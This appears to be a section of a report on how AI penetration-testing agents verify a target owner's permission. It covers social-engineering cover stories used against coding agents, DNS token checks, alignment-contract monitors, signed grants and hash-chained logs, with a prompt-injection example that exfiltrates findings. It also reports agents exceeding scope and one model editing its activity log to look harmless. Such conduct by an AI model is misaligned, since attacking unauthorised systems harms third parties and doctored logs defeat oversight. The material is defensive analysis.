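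Other criminals have used different cover stories. eSecurity Planet's *Russian-Speaking Hackers Used Cursor AI in Attacks on Seven Companies, Report Says* (2026) describes hackers who repeatedly told Cursor's coding agent that they were running legitimate security tests. According to Claims Journal (2026), they also fooled the agent by claiming that the attack was a simulation. Ahmed (2026), in *AI Let An Amateur Hacker Breach 14 Companies With Incredibly Simple Prompts*, mentions attackers who said they were hunting for a bug bounty while they stole data from the Mexican government. The bug bounty claim would have been the easiest for an agent to check, because public bounty programs publish their rules.

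#### Cairn and the limits of a developer's control

Cairn is an open-source system that directs AI agents toward a goal, and both testers and criminals use it to break into computers. In *Inside Cairn* (2026), a report for the security company NorForge, Snorre Fagerland found more than 20 exposed control panels that probably belonged to criminals, and others that appeared to belong to legitimate red teams. Reuters' *How one hacker used AI agents and a few thousand dollars* (2026) reports that one of the hackers Fagerland watched broke into the websites of more than 100 companies.

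The security company Palo Alto Networks studied attackers who used Cairn against at least 19 organizations in August and September 2026. The attackers gained access or took data at 10 of them (Zorz, 2026, *Attackers breached 10 organizations with an open-source AI pentest framework*). Each operation automatically generated a file stating that the client had approved the work. The attackers used models from the Chinese developers Zhipu and DeepSeek, and none of the models refused. An agent that accepts any written statement of permission may therefore be relying on one that its own harness produced.

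Anthropic and OpenAI can decide who gets access to their own models, but they can't stop anyone from downloading Cairn and connecting it to another company's model. Their vetting may push some criminals toward less restrictive models without reducing the number of attacks.

### How the industry vets human testers

A client that hires a testing firm can check the firm, its employees and its insurance. CREST, an international industry body, accredits firms and examines individual testers. In Britain, the NCSC approves firms to test public bodies under its CHECK scheme.

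CHECK's requirements cover both competence and trustworthiness. The Cyber Scheme, which runs exams for testers, says a firm must get a security certificate for the systems where it keeps customer data and submit two recent test reports written by a proposed team leader. Every tester needs a government security clearance, which involves background checks.

Testers also need professional titles. In 2024, NCSC's *CHECK Scheme Standard* replaced a list of approved exams with titles from the UK Cyber Security Council, though according to CREST, candidates must still pass an approved exam to get one. Cradduck's *What testers need to know about the changes to the CHECK scheme* (2025) gives March 2026 as the deadline for ordinary team members to get one. Cradduck also tells firms to expect frequent reviews of their reports, so a firm can't rely on a past inspection.

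According to NCSC's *Assured CHECK Scheme Buyer's Guide*, each test has one accountable team leader, who must remain reachable until the test ends. A client with a problem therefore knows whom to call.

Outside such schemes, clients often look for individual certificates. One of the best known is the OSCP, whose candidates have to break into practice machines during a supervised exam. Many clients also ask for proof of insurance, which may pay for some of the damage if a test goes wrong but doesn't replace the owner's consent.

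### What Anthropic and OpenAI check

Anthropic and OpenAI both offer approved users fewer refusals on security work. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program has had three tiers since October 2026, and OpenAI's trusted-access program, Daybreak, has two.

| Tier | Who may apply | Work that approval makes easier |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Defense Access | Individuals and organizations | Responding to incidents, analyzing malware, and confirming weaknesses |
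| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Organizations | Authorized penetration tests, red-team exercises, and writing exploits |
| Anthropic: Specialized Access | Organizations | Authorized tests of critical systems, such as power grids |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organizations | Defensive work much like that of Anthropic's first tier |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Organizations | Advanced authorized security assessments and vulnerability research |

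#### Anthropic's program

Individuals who apply to Anthropic must show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organization gives its legal name, address and registration number. For Red Team Access, it must also declare that it carries out background checks, controls its testers' devices and limits their outgoing network connections. Approval covers at most 75 people, all from the team named in the application.

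Anthropic relies partly on the industry's vetting. A testing firm can qualify for Red Team Access with a CREST or CHECK accreditation, or with recent public credit for discovering a vulnerability. A smaller firm without such proof needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two certified testers, and a recent client reference or redacted work document.

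Anthropic asks in-house and government red teams to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. It doesn't list this requirement for testing firms, which is odd because they are the applicants most likely to attack someone else's systems.

Firms need a second approval before they use the program for clients. Anthropic currently grants it for managed services, in which the firm's own staff operate the model and the client sees only finished work that the staff have reviewed. The firm must explain how the service runs and name a company officer who signs off on it. But Anthropic approves the service as a whole, and doesn't ask in its instructions for evidence that each client has agreed to a test. The terms a firm accepts may require it to get that agreement, but Anthropic is then relying on the firm's promise.

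Specialized Access comes closest to checking permission. Applicants must show that they are allowed to test the relevant types of system, and Anthropic reviews each application with the US government. But permission to test power grids in general doesn't show that the owner of a particular grid has agreed to a test on a given date.

Anthropic's Usage Policy applies in full at every tier. Anthropic also bans denial-of-service attacks, mass destruction of data, physical damage, extortion, election interference and any request with "stated malicious intent". The last ban might catch a criminal who carelessly admits bad intent, but most of the attackers described above stated a respectable purpose.

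#### OpenAI's program

OpenAI may ask applicants about their organization, its security skills and the work they want to do. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that individuals must also verify their identity with a government ID. Since September 1, 2026, they have also needed a passkey stored on a physical device, which is much harder to steal than a password.

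After approval, an administrator still has to switch Daybreak on for particular users or projects. Daybreak Blue reduces refusals on some models, but the newest, GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, keep their standard safeguards. Daybreak Red reduces refusals on those too and gives access to specialized security models, although the most recent of these, GPT-6 Cyber, requires separate approval.

OpenAI's Daybreak approval doesn't authorize users to test systems they don't own. They need explicit authorization for that, and OpenAI's Cyber Abuse Policy bans going beyond whatever authorization they have. OpenAI also forbids approved organizations from passing their access on to customers.

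### A vetted tester without permission

Vetting can't replace authorization because it shows that the requester is a tester, not that the target's owner agreed to this test. The Iowa testers were professionals working for an established firm, but the sheriff objected that the county owned the courthouse, and no certificate would have resolved that objection.

A vetted firm can also have the target's agreement for one test and lack it for the next. Suppose the firm testing Alder Books holds a CREST accreditation and has Anthropic's approval for client work. Alder agrees to add stock.alder.example to the scope, and the first test goes well. A year later, Alder's chief information officer orders the same test again, forgetting that Alder has since sold its warehouse business, including the server behind that name. The firm is as well qualified as before, and nobody has lied. But the server's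 new owner hasn't agreed to the test, so an agent that relied on the firm's credentials would attack the server without permission.

People can also have permission without credentials. A shopkeeper who rents a server may test her own software on it, within the hosting company's rules, even if she has never taken a security exam. As an individual, she can't get Red Team Access or apply for Daybreak Red. The developers may have good reasons to exclude her, since she could damage something by mistake, but those reasons concern her skill and the risk of misuse rather than whether she has permission.

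Human testing firms don't usually confuse vetting with consent, because the client does the vetting. When Alder checks a firm's accreditation, it is deciding whether to let the firm attack Alder's own systems, and it gives permission by signing. Anthropic may check the same accreditation before the firm has a client. The firm then uses Anthropic's approval on many jobs, and Anthropic hasn't seen anyone's consent to any of them.

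Vetting can make a false claim of permission more dangerous, because an approved user gets fewer refusals and the claim is more likely to result in an attack. This may be an acceptable risk if approved users rarely lie or make mistakes, and vetting probably excludes many people who would. An experienced tester is also more likely to notice a gap in the scope. But neither company has published figures on how often approved users exceed their permission.

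### Whether being identifiable deters lying

Supporters of vetting can reply that it doesn't need to prove consent, because most people won't invent a client if they can be identified and have a lot to lose. An anonymous criminal who lies to an agent risks little more than losing an account. A verified tester who lies could lose access to the models, a professional title and a career, and the police could trace them.

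The developers have added to this pressure. Anthropic normally requires approved users to let it retain their data, which it says helps it monitor misuse and "detect bad actors". Under OpenAI's terms, most business customers who misuse their approved access must cover whatever OpenAI has to pay third parties as a result, without the usual limits on their liability. This gives those customers a strong reason to check their authorization documents.

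Vetting the requester might have hindered the spies of 2025, who would have needed a convincing company as well as a convincing story. But a government can set up a company, and its agents may not fear arrest in another country.

Stolen accounts are a more common problem. The amateur's copy of Claude had belonged to a software developer, and Help Net Security reports that the amateur kept other stolen copies in his files. Anyone who traced the account would have found the developer first. Stronger logins make such thefts harder, but an attacker who takes over a verified tester's logged-in computer may still be able to use the tester's access.

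The amateur was also easy to identify once someone looked, because he had asked Claude to improve a résumé with his full name on it. He evidently didn't expect anyone to read his sessions. Vetting deters people only if they expect someone to notice that they lied, and an attack can be over before anyone notices.

Deterrence also doesn't prevent honest mistakes. Alder's chief information officer believed that Alder still owned the server, so no threat of punishment would have stopped her from signing the second order.

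## How can an agent check that the target's owner agreed?

Someone who works for a target's owner can usually make changes that a stranger can't, such as adding a page to the website. To screen out customers who name somebody else's site, several companies that sell automated penetration tests ask for proof of control, a technical check that the customer can change the target or its domain records.

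One of these products is AWS Security Agent, an AI service that tests web applications. AWS (2026) made it generally available on March 31 for targets in its own cloud, in rival clouds and on customers' premises. The usual setup doesn't involve an authorization letter, so the service depends on the technical check to stop customers from testing other people's sites.

### How AWS checks a domain

The check uses the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's public directory. DNS translates names such as shop.alder.example into numerical addresses, and it can also hold short pieces of text called TXT records. Suppose Alder Books wants to test its shop. The steps come from AWS's *Enable an application domain for penetration testing*.

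1. Alder enters the name shop.alder.example and chooses a verification method.
2. AWS generates a token, which is a string of characters for Alder to publish.
3. Alder's administrator copies the token into a TXT record for the domain, or into a file at a fixed address on the web server.
4. Alder selects "Verify", and AWS looks for the token in that place.
5. If AWS finds the token, Alder can start the test. Until then, testing stays disabled.

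Anyone can read a TXT record, but only someone with access to the domain's settings can add one. A stranger could get a token from AWS for Alder's shop but couldn't add it to the shop's domain records. The spies who told Claude Code that they worked for security firms would have failed at the third step for any target they hadn't already broken into.

One token can cover many systems. After Alder verifies alder.example, it can test shop.alder.example, stock.alder.example and every other subdomain without a new token. Outside services need no token because the agent doesn't test them. AWS's *Enable penetration test* suggests listing login and payment providers as domains the agent may contact but not attack. The network blocks requests to anything that is neither a target nor on that list.

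AWS uses a different check for applications on private networks, which outsiders can't reach. It confirms that the application's name leads to an address in a range reserved for private use. The customer must register the full name because this method doesn't cover subdomains. The customer doesn't need a token but must connect the agent to the network from an AWS account. If the network belongs to another account, someone there must share it first. Sharing is some evidence that the network's owner is cooperating, though people share networks for many reasons. If AWS can't reach a private application during setup, the customer can still save the test, and AWS tries to verify the application again when the test starts.

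Customers who have permission but can't place a token can open a support case and explain why they are authorized. AWS then presumably has to weigh the same kinds of documents as anyone else would.

### Similar checks in other products

Aikido, F5 and Snyk use nearly the same check in their testing products. F5's *Verify Application in Web App Scanning* requires a customer who wants to test customerportal.acmeinc.com to verify the parent domain, acmeinc.com. This excludes people who control only one subdomain. But once the parent domain is verified, F5 automatically verifies every application the customer later adds under it.

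Snyk lets customers run quick scans of a site's encryption, cookies and the technical headers it sends with each page before they prove that they control the site. Any visitor's browser receives most of this information anyway. Customers must prove control before running anything more intrusive.

The companies disagree about whether the check proves that a customer is authorized to test. Snyk's *Verify domain ownership* says it proves that customers "own the domain and are authorized to run security tests", and Aikido's *Domain Verification* says the same. AWS also calls the check proof of ownership, but makes customers responsible for having authorization to test every system the test may affect.

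AWS (2026) also publishes instructions requiring AI assistants that start these tests for a user to always confirm first that the user is authorized. An assistant will probably do this by asking the user, who can reply with the same kind of unsupported claim that the token was meant to improve on.

### Control, ownership and authority

A token shows that someone could change a domain record or a file. That person's organization may still not own the systems behind the domain name, and the person may not have the authority to permit an attack on them.

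Suppose Alder rents its help pages from a software company and points help.alder.example at that company's servers. If Alder's administrator adds a TXT record to alder.example, the check covers every subdomain, including the help pages. But the software company owns the servers and may host other customers' pages on them. Such arrangements are common. Software Secured, a testing firm, cites GitHub Pages and Heroku as examples of outside services a subdomain may point to.

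A token in a TXT record shows control of a name, while a token in a file shows control of the website at that name. If stock.alder.example still points to the warehouse server that Alder sold, a TXT record at alder.example would pass the check, and the agent would attack the new owner's machine. A file at stock.alder.example would be a better test, because Alder's staff could no longer put one there. But AWS extends both methods to subdomains, so a file on Alder's main website would also let the agent attack the warehouse server.

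An outside web agency could pass either check. Alder might give the agency access to its domain records and web server to keep the shop running. The agency would then control both without owning them, and a contract to maintain a shop doesn't normally include permission to attack it. An agency employee might run a test anyway, believing it was part of the job.

A former employee whose login still works could also place a token, and so could a criminal who had already broken in, though neither has the authority to permit an attack. For example, the intruder whose script Alder's tester found on the web server could have used that script to create the verification file.

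People with authority often lack control, too. Alder's chief information officer can approve a test without knowing how to edit a DNS record, and the testing firm she hires has no access to Alder's domain, so they need Alder's administrator to place the token. In an ordinary test this is useful, because a second person at Alder learns about the test and can object. In a covert test it may spoil the results, since the administrator could be one of the people whose reactions Alder wants to measure.

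The administrator may also not realize what the token permits. Companies add TXT records for email and many other services, so another long string might go unnoticed. Someone who adds it as a favor to a colleague has shown control of the domain without knowingly agreeing to a test.

A token from the right person still doesn't show which acts the owner permits. AWS says it instructs its agent to prove a database weakness harmlessly, for example by reading the database's version number instead of deleting a table. But the researcher Richard Fan found that the agent sometimes tried to delete tables, according to tl;dr sec's *Sandboxing AI Agents, Trivy Compromised, Pentesting AWS' AI Pentester*. AWS recommends running the agent only on a version of the application that isn't yet in public use. A customer who ignored that advice might have agreed to a test without expecting to lose data.

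### When the check is out of date

IANS's *Researcher Manipulates AWS AI Pentester Beyond Authorized Targets* (2026) reports that Fan could also get past the service's ownership check and have the agent test websites he didn't control. AWS has probably fixed this flaw. Fan found five flaws but, according to tl;dr sec, discussed only four because AWS had not yet fixed the fifth.

AWS now also restricts tests of private networks to private addresses (*Connect agent to private VPC resources*). Its December 2025 user guide had no such limit (AWS, 2025). The new rule should keep these tests away from public websites, but AWS doesn't say whether Fan's work prompted the change.

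His finding is an example of a common software weakness, in which a program checks a fact, waits, and then acts as if the fact were still true. Alder might verify alder.example in January, sell the warehouse business in March and order a test in June. AWS's *TargetDomain* reference page includes a field for the date and time of verification, so a careful customer could see that the check was five months old. F5 tells customers they can delete the token once the domain is verified, so if F5 looked for it again in June, it might find nothing even if the customer had sold nothing.

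Control of a target can also change without a sale. AWS's *Threat tactic spotlight* describes "dangling" DNS records, which still point to a cloud resource that a company has stopped using. An attacker can take over the abandoned resource and receive the company's visitors. If Alder had forgotten such a record, an agent that tested every subdomain of alder.example could attack a stranger's system.

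IANS, a security research and advisory firm, recommends that organizations reconfirm ownership before every target and every action, and stop the agent if a DNS change, a redirect or untrusted content takes it outside the authorized systems. A DNS lookup usually takes a fraction of a second, so checking before every action may be practical even when an agent sends thousands of requests. At a minimum, an agent should check each new target and repeat the check during a long test, because an administrator could move a website to another server before the test ends. AWS's tests, for example, can last 24 hours.

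Rechecking works only if the owner leaves the token in place, so the owner can easily withdraw permission by deleting it. If Alder deletes the record, the next check fails and the agent stops. A check may still pass for a while after the deletion, because many DNS servers keep copies of old answers. F5 warns that changes can take up to 48 hours to spread. An agent can avoid most of this delay by querying the servers that hold the domain's original records.

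A site's owner can do little to prevent a mistaken test. IANS reports that Fan thought website owners depended heavily on the vendor's safeguards. AWS says it monitors attempts to reach addresses outside the target and ends all of an account's running tests if it detects abuse. That can limit the damage, but the agent may already have sent requests to the wrong site by then.

### What an agent could check alone

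An AI agent without such a service could run a similar check with an ordinary random string generator and a DNS lookup tool. It would generate a token, ask the requester to have it added to the target domain's DNS records, and then check the records itself. A requester who really worked with Alder could probably arrange this within a day.

A token is better evidence than a document because the agent reads it from the target. A requester who sends a letter controls everything in it, including the signature and the phone number. The agent chooses the token's string and checks that it appears in a place where a stranger can't write, such as Alder's domain records. Someone who forges Alder's letterhead still can't edit those records. Using a new token for each test also prevents anyone from reusing last year's permission.

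The check would have helped in the Opus 4.7 incident, in which the model attacked a real company whose name nearly matched the fictional one. If the harness had required a token on each new target's domain before an attack, this one could not have started, because nobody at Anthropic could have put a token on the real company's domain. The model wouldn't have needed to work out whether the company was real.

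But a token contains far less information than a letter. It doesn't show who approved the test, when it may run or which methods are allowed. An agent could connect the two by asking for a record that includes the letter's hash:

```
alder.example  TXT  "penetration test approved; token=7c1e94d2b6f0; letter-hash=3fa85b..."
```

The opening words state the record's purpose, so Alder's administrator is less likely to add it without thinking. The token shows that the record is new. The hash matches only one version of the letter, so the requester can't change the letter afterward unnoticed. The administrator might still lack the authority to approve the test, so if the test is risky, someone should also call the company on an independently obtained number.

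Tokens are less useful for systems that don't have names. Alder's scope includes 16 numerical addresses, and one of them is for a database with no website where a file could be placed. A TXT record for shop.alder.example doesn't show who owns that database. The agent could look up the address in a public registry, but if Alder rents its servers, the registry may list only the hosting company. The agent would then need confirmation from the host, or evidence from inside Alder's hosting account that the address currently belongs to Alder.

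The check also protects better against a dishonest requester than against a dishonest operator, who can use the harness to fake the DNS answers. AWS runs the check on its own systems, which makes it harder for customers to cheat, although Fan still confused it. A company that sells access to an AI security agent could do the same, but someone who downloads an open-source agent can remove the check.

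An honest operator has a different reason not to leave the check to the model, which might explain away a missing token. Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5 both found reasons to continue when the evidence suggested they should stop. Comparing two strings takes no judgment, so the harness can check the token and keep the attack tools off until the strings match.

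## Can rules of engagement become limits that software enforces?

An operator can write an agent's scope in the prompt or load it into the harness. If Alder's 16 addresses appear only in the prompt, the model has to remember them for hundreds of steps, notice when a link leads to an address outside the list, and ignore any statement on a web page that the scope has grown. Anthropic's scope reminders to Mythos 5 lost half their effect within two turns.

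A harness that holds the list can check every request against it before running anything. The model may still issue a command to scan 203.0.113.16, the first address past the end of Alder's range. The harness will block that command whether the model lost track of the list, misread it or acted on a false message.

dos Santos (2026), in *From Capability to Assurance in Autonomous Penetration-Testing Harnesses*, argues for the second approach. When the scope exists only in the prompt, the operator may not learn that the agent crossed a legal line until someone reads the final report. dos Santos looked for a signed scope that software enforces in the published descriptions of PentestGPT, cochise and a third testing agent, MAPTA, and found none. Their code may still contain checks that the descriptions leave out.

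The prompt is still useful for rules that no program can apply reliably, such as Alder's ban on changing customer records. It makes sense for an operator to put the whole agreement in the prompt and enforce as much of it as possible in the harness.

### Alignment contracts

In *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems*, David, Guarnieri and Gervais (2026) work out what the harness would need. They turn the terms of a test into an "alignment contract", a precise specification. A program called a monitor checks each action against the contract before the action is taken. Their example is a short engagement letter for a test of example.com.

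| Part of the contract | Symbol | Term in the sample letter |
|---|---|---|
| Targets | S | All subdomains of example.com |
| Allowed actions | E_allow | Web requests of the GET and HEAD types |
| Forbidden actions | E_forbid | Using files or starting programs on the agent's own machine |
| Budget | B | 10,000 web requests in total |
| Where findings may go | D | The operator's dashboard only |

A GET request retrieves a page, and a HEAD request retrieves only the technical headers sent with it. Three more parts of the contract specify what the monitor should count, how much each action costs, and what information an action would send and where.

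David and colleagues call the letter typical of real agreements, but most testers would find it very restrictive. An agent under these terms couldn't submit a login form or start a port scanner.

The monitor allows an action only if it passes five tests. In the formula, *e* is the proposed action, *τ* is the record of actions already carried out, and *C* is the contract. Each action has a class *σ*, such as a network request, and details *p*, such as its destination.

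```
Adm(e, τ, C) holds if and only if

1. S(target(e))                        the target is in scope
2. (σ, p) ∈ E_allow                    the action is allowed
3. (σ, p) ∉ E_forbid                   the action is not forbidden
4. cost_r(e) + Σ cost_r(e_j) ≤ B(r)    the budget covers it
5. D(c, s)                             its data may go there
```

For each resource *r* that has a budget, the fourth test adds the amount the new action would use to the amount used by everything in the record. After 9,999 requests, the agent may send one more. The fifth test applies to every class of data *c* that the action would send to a destination *s*. If one clause allows an action and another forbids it, the monitor refuses the action.

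#### Six requests under the sample letter

| | Request | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GET api.example.com/users | Allowed | Listed target, allowed type |
| 2 | HEAD login.example.com | Allowed | Listed target, allowed type |
| 3 | GET api.example.com/admin | Allowed | Listed target, allowed type |
| 4 | GET admin.example-corp.com | Refused | Target out of scope |
| 5 | POST api.example.com/login, with an attack on the database | Refused | POST is not an allowed type |
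| 6 | GET evil.com, with data in the address | Refused | Target out of scope, and findings may not go there |

The server answers the third request by redirecting the agent to admin.example-corp.com, which isn't a subdomain of example.com, though the name looks related. The monitor treats following the redirect as a new request and refuses it. Refused requests don't enter the record, so the agent has used three of its 10,000 requests.

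The fifth request fails only because it uses POST, which sends data to a server. The monitor has access to a request's destination, port, protocol, type and size, but not its contents or the page requested. If the agent put the same database attack into the address of a GET request, the request would pass all five tests. The client may want a penetration test to include that attack, but on a badly built site a GET request can also delete a record, and this contract couldn't prevent that.

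Hidden text on an api.example.com page tricked the agent into making the sixth request, which would send every vulnerability the agent had found to evil.com. The monitor stops the request without having to detect the trick. If the hidden text had told the agent to send the findings to another page on api.example.com, the target would have passed. The monitor would then refuse only if the software describing the request had reported that the request contained findings.

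### Gaps in ordinary scope wording

Writing the contract forced David and colleagues to settle questions that the sample letter leaves open.

A subdomain of example.com may be an alias for a server at a content delivery network, an outside company that serves copies of many customers' sites, or it may lead to a private address on an internal network. Before the test, a program therefore converts the names in the contract into a list of addresses and ports. It follows aliases according to a fixed policy, rejects private addresses unless the contract lists them, and keeps the results for a set period so that a later DNS change can't redirect the test.

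Someone still has to choose the policy. An address at a content delivery network may also serve other companies' websites, so a monitor that checked only addresses and ports could let the agent attack one of them. Excluding the network avoids this, but may exclude the client's main website too.

Many pages load scripts, fonts or videos from other companies. If the monitor blocks those requests, the site may not work well enough to test. David and colleagues suggest a second list of hosts from which the agent may fetch files under stricter rules, for example without sending passwords. AWS Security Agent similarly has a list of domains that the agent may contact but not attack.

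The sample contract counts only the finished web request, not the name lookup, connection and encryption setup that come before it. An agent may bundle several requests or send many over one connection, so the monitor counts the requests actually sent rather than relying on the agent's own tally.

The sample budget limits only the total number of requests, so the agent could send all 10,000 in the first minute and perhaps knock the site offline. Setting a limit per minute would require an extension to the contract language.

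**Test windows.** The contract has no clause for dates or hours. The monitor records the time of each action, but none of its five tests uses that time. David and colleagues acknowledge that test windows matter in practice but leave them out of the version covered by their proofs. The operator would need a separate check to enforce Alder's testing hours.

A test may also have to obey several sets of rules. Suppose Alder allows 50,000 requests and its hosting company allows 20,000. David and colleagues define a way to combine two contracts. The combined contract allows only the targets, actions and destinations that both allow, forbids whatever either forbids, and takes the smaller budget, here 20,000 requests. They prove that an agent that satisfies the combined contract also satisfies both originals, provided the originals count costs and data flows the same way.

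### Whether every action passes through the monitor

David and colleagues prove that the actions a monitor lets through satisfy the contract, whatever the model does. The record starts empty, so it breaks no rule, and the monitor adds an action only if it passes all five tests, so the record never contains a violation. They checked the proof in Lean, a program that verifies mathematical arguments.

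This works only if every action of the kinds covered passes through the monitor before it takes effect, which is hard to ensure. An agent that can write and run its own programs may open a network connection directly, and a monitor that only checks calls to the official web tool will miss it. Monitoring at the operating-system level would catch the connection, but encryption may already have hidden whether the request is a GET or a POST. The monitor therefore has to read web requests before they are encrypted, for example in a proxy that relays all the agent's traffic, and the operator has to block every other route out.

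Inspecting the agent's programs in advance can't replace this. David and colleagues show that no method can correctly decide whether any given program will ever attempt something forbidden. For the same reason, no program can always predict whether another will finish running. A monitor can instead check what each tool does as it runs, if the tool can't bypass the monitor.

An agent can also get around the limits by using a machine it has broken into. Suppose the agent takes over a web server within Alder's scope and instructs it to scan a neighboring machine that belongs to someone else. A monitor that checks destinations would allow this, because the agent's own traffic goes only to the permitted server. The operator could limit which commands the agent may send to compromised machines, or Alder could use its firewall to block those machines from reaching anything outside the scope. The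 firewall is probably more reliable, because the agent can phrase the same command in countless ways.

David and colleagues designed the contract language but did not build or measure a complete monitor. Their proof is good evidence that the rules are coherent, but it provides little evidence of how often a real harness would miss something.

### A grant that the client signs

In the alignment-contract design, the operator supplies the contract. dos Santos adds evidence that the client agreed to it, in the form of a signed grant that the harness checks before each action. The grant identifies:

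- the issuer, meaning the client whose key signed it
- the operator, the particular test, and the copy of the harness that may use the grant
- the targets, as host names, address ranges or the opening parts of web addresses
- the ceiling, which is the most serious kind of action and the highest level of risk allowed
- the type of environment
- the start and end of the validity period
- a nonce, which is a value meant for a single use, so that nobody can reuse an old grant

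The harness may allow an action *a* on a target *t* only if all of these conditions hold, where *A* is the grant and *σ* now stands for its signature:

```
verify(A, σ, K_iss)  ∧  nbf ≤ now ≤ exp  ∧  fresh(nonce)
∧  aud(A) = self  ∧  (t, a) ⊑ A  ∧  (t, a) ⊑ cfg
```

| Condition | In words |
|---|---|
| verify(A, σ, K_iss) | The signature matches the grant and the issuer's key |
| nbf ≤ now ≤ exp | The current time is between the grant's start and end |
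| fresh(nonce) | Nobody has used this grant before |
| aud(A) = self | The grant is for this copy of the harness |
| (t, a) ⊑ A | The grant covers this action on this target |
| (t, a) ⊑ cfg | The operator's local settings cover it too |

The symbol ∧ means "and", and ⊑ means "is within". Read literally, the nonce condition would reject the second action of every test, so the harness presumably treats a nonce as fresh for the whole run in which it first appears.

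The last two conditions let the operator narrow the client's permission but not widen it. If Alder's grant covers 16 addresses and the firm's settings list 10 of them, the agent may attack only those 10. If the settings list 20, the agent may attack only those that are also in the grant.

The validity period would keep Alder's testers from continuing after the last night of the test. But it has only one start and one end, so it can't limit them to the hours between 10 p.m. and 5 a.m. To enforce those hours, Alder would have to issue a new grant each night, or the firm would have to put the hours in its local settings.

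#### Who holds the key

NeuroSploit, the open-source testing agent that dos Santos built to try out these ideas, currently signs grants with a shared secret. The same secret creates and checks the signature, so anyone who can check a grant can also sign one. If Alder and the testing firm both hold the secret, a valid signature doesn't show which of them signed the grant. The firm could add a server to the list, sign the new version, and later claim that Alder had approved it.

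dos Santos therefore recommends a digital signature made with a private key that only Alder holds. The firm's harness could then use Alder's public key to check grants but could not create or extend them. In a dispute, Alder's insurer or a court could check the signature too, without having to trust the firm's records.

This protects Alder mainly against mistakes and against false claims afterward. A dishonest operator can still replace Alder's public key in the harness with another or delete the check. Alder may also need to withdraw a grant early. For this, dos Santos proposes a list of canceled grants and short validity periods.

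#### The tests on NeuroSploit

| Test | Expected result | Actual result |
|---|---|---|
| Valid grant | Accept | Accepted |
| Grant altered after signing | Refuse | Refused |
| Grant signed with the wrong key | Refuse | Refused |
| Expired grant | Refuse | Flagged as expired |
| Local settings include a host outside the grant | Drop the host | Dropped |
| Main target outside the grant | Refuse | Scanned |

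The last result is a serious failure. NeuroSploit removed the forbidden host from the list its agents could use, but it never compared the run's main target with the grant. It went ahead with reconnaissance and logged the start of the test as "allow". An operator who typed the wrong company's address could have scanned that company while holding a valid grant from Alder.

dos Santos reports this openly, gives NeuroSploit only partial credit for enforcing authorization, and calls the missing comparison the first thing to fix. As the tool's developer, dos Santos had an interest in a good result, which makes the reported failure more convincing than the successes. The tests were also easy ones. They ran from the command line without a language model, so no agent was trying to get around the check.

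dos Santos also lists harder tests, most of which nobody has run yet. They include redirects, DNS changes during a test, and deceptive web addresses. An example is `shop.alder.example@198.51.100.40`, which begins with a permitted name but leads to the address after the @ sign. A careless program might read the first part, approve the request, and send it to a stranger's server.

### Logs that reveal tampering

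A client may want to know afterward whether the limits held. The testing firm's activity log should show this, but someone at the firm, or an agent with access to the file, could have edited it. In the UK AISI incident, Mythos 5 edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless.

NeuroSploit links its log entries in a hash chain. Each entry has a hash computed from the entry's contents and the hash before it:

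```
h_i = H(r_i ∥ h_(i−1))
```

Here *r_i* is the new entry, *h_(i−1)* is the previous hash, ∥ joins the two, and *H* is the hash function. If someone changes the fifth entry, its hash no longer matches, and neither does any hash after it. Deleting an entry or swapping two also breaks the chain. NeuroSploit's automated tests confirm that it detects altered, removed and reordered entries, and that it logs refused actions as well as completed ones.

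Someone who controls the whole file can still rewrite the entries and recompute every hash, or delete the last few entries and leave a shorter but valid chain. To make such changes detectable, the harness has to send the latest hash at intervals to a place the firm can't change. Dos Santos suggests a trusted timestamping service, storage that nobody can overwrite, or a public log. Emailing the hash to Alder every hour would also work, because a log the firm rewrote later wouldn't match the hashes Alder had received. NeuroSploit doesn't yet send its hashes out this way.

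An unbroken hash chain can still contain a bad decision. When NeuroSploit scanned the target outside its grant, it recorded "allow", and a hash chain would have preserved that entry. To notice the error, a reviewer would have to compare the targets in the log with the grant.

### Sending doubtful cases to a person

Some requests are hard for a program to classify, so David and colleagues put a second check in front of the monitor. This check examines a request's content and apparent purpose, and can block the request with an explanation or send an ambiguous one to a human for approval. They don't claim that the check is reliable, since a clever attacker may fool it. If it wrongly approves a request to an unlisted server, the monitor should still block the request.

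The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, recommends in *Best Practices to Achieve the Benefits of Agentic AI in Pentesting* (2026) that a human approve any action that is ambiguous or high-risk, or that follows a successful break-in. It also recommends that software enforce the agent's "contract" by filtering outgoing traffic and blocking destructive commands, such as one that deletes a database table.

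Requiring approval after every break-in would slow a test considerably, because much of the work begins at that point. A person who has to approve hundreds of routine steps may also stop reading them. In *Calibrated Decision Models for Autonomous Penetration-Testing Harnesses*, dos Santos (2026) proposes using a small model to estimate the probability that a reported weakness is real, false or in need of review. The harness then sends a person only the findings for which review is the most likely answer. An operator could try the same method on doubtful targets, but a wrong guess there would mean attacking a stranger's system, while a wrong guess about a finding puts an error in a report.

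The approver also needs the authority to decide. If the agent finds stock.alder.example, only Alder, not an employee of the testing firm, can add it to the scope. David and colleagues leave changes to a running contract for future work, but suggest that each change request carry evidence a machine can check, such as a signature. If Alder held the signing key, it could find out who owns the server and then sign a new grant that includes it. The harness would keep refusing access to the server until the new grant arrived, however confident the firm's employee was.

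### Standards for autonomous testing

In April, OWASP, a nonprofit known for its guidance on web security, published the first version of its *Autonomous Penetration Testing Standard* (2026). The standard makes many of these ideas mandatory for any tool that claims to conform. The tool must check the scope before each action, handle time limits and time zones, have a policy on redirects, and enforce its list of allowed actions outside the model. It must also consult a human when the scope is unclear and keep its log in a hash chain.

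The standard has 173 requirements in three cumulative tiers, according to OWASP's project overview, *APTS*. The 72 in the lowest tier are meant to ensure that a tool stays in scope, stops immediately on command and leaves a record. All the rules in the previous paragraph belong to that tier. Tools are not required to store the log where the agent's own software can't reach it until the second tier. Astra, which sells an autonomous testing tool, says the standard also gives humans 15 minutes to respond to decisions about exploiting a weakness or moving to another machine.

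OWASP requires tools to validate rules of engagement but doesn't prescribe a file format. In April, the contributor Hinotoi-agent (2026) added an optional template in three common machine-readable formats. The template could save a testing firm from retyping a client's terms, a step that can put a wrong address in the scope.

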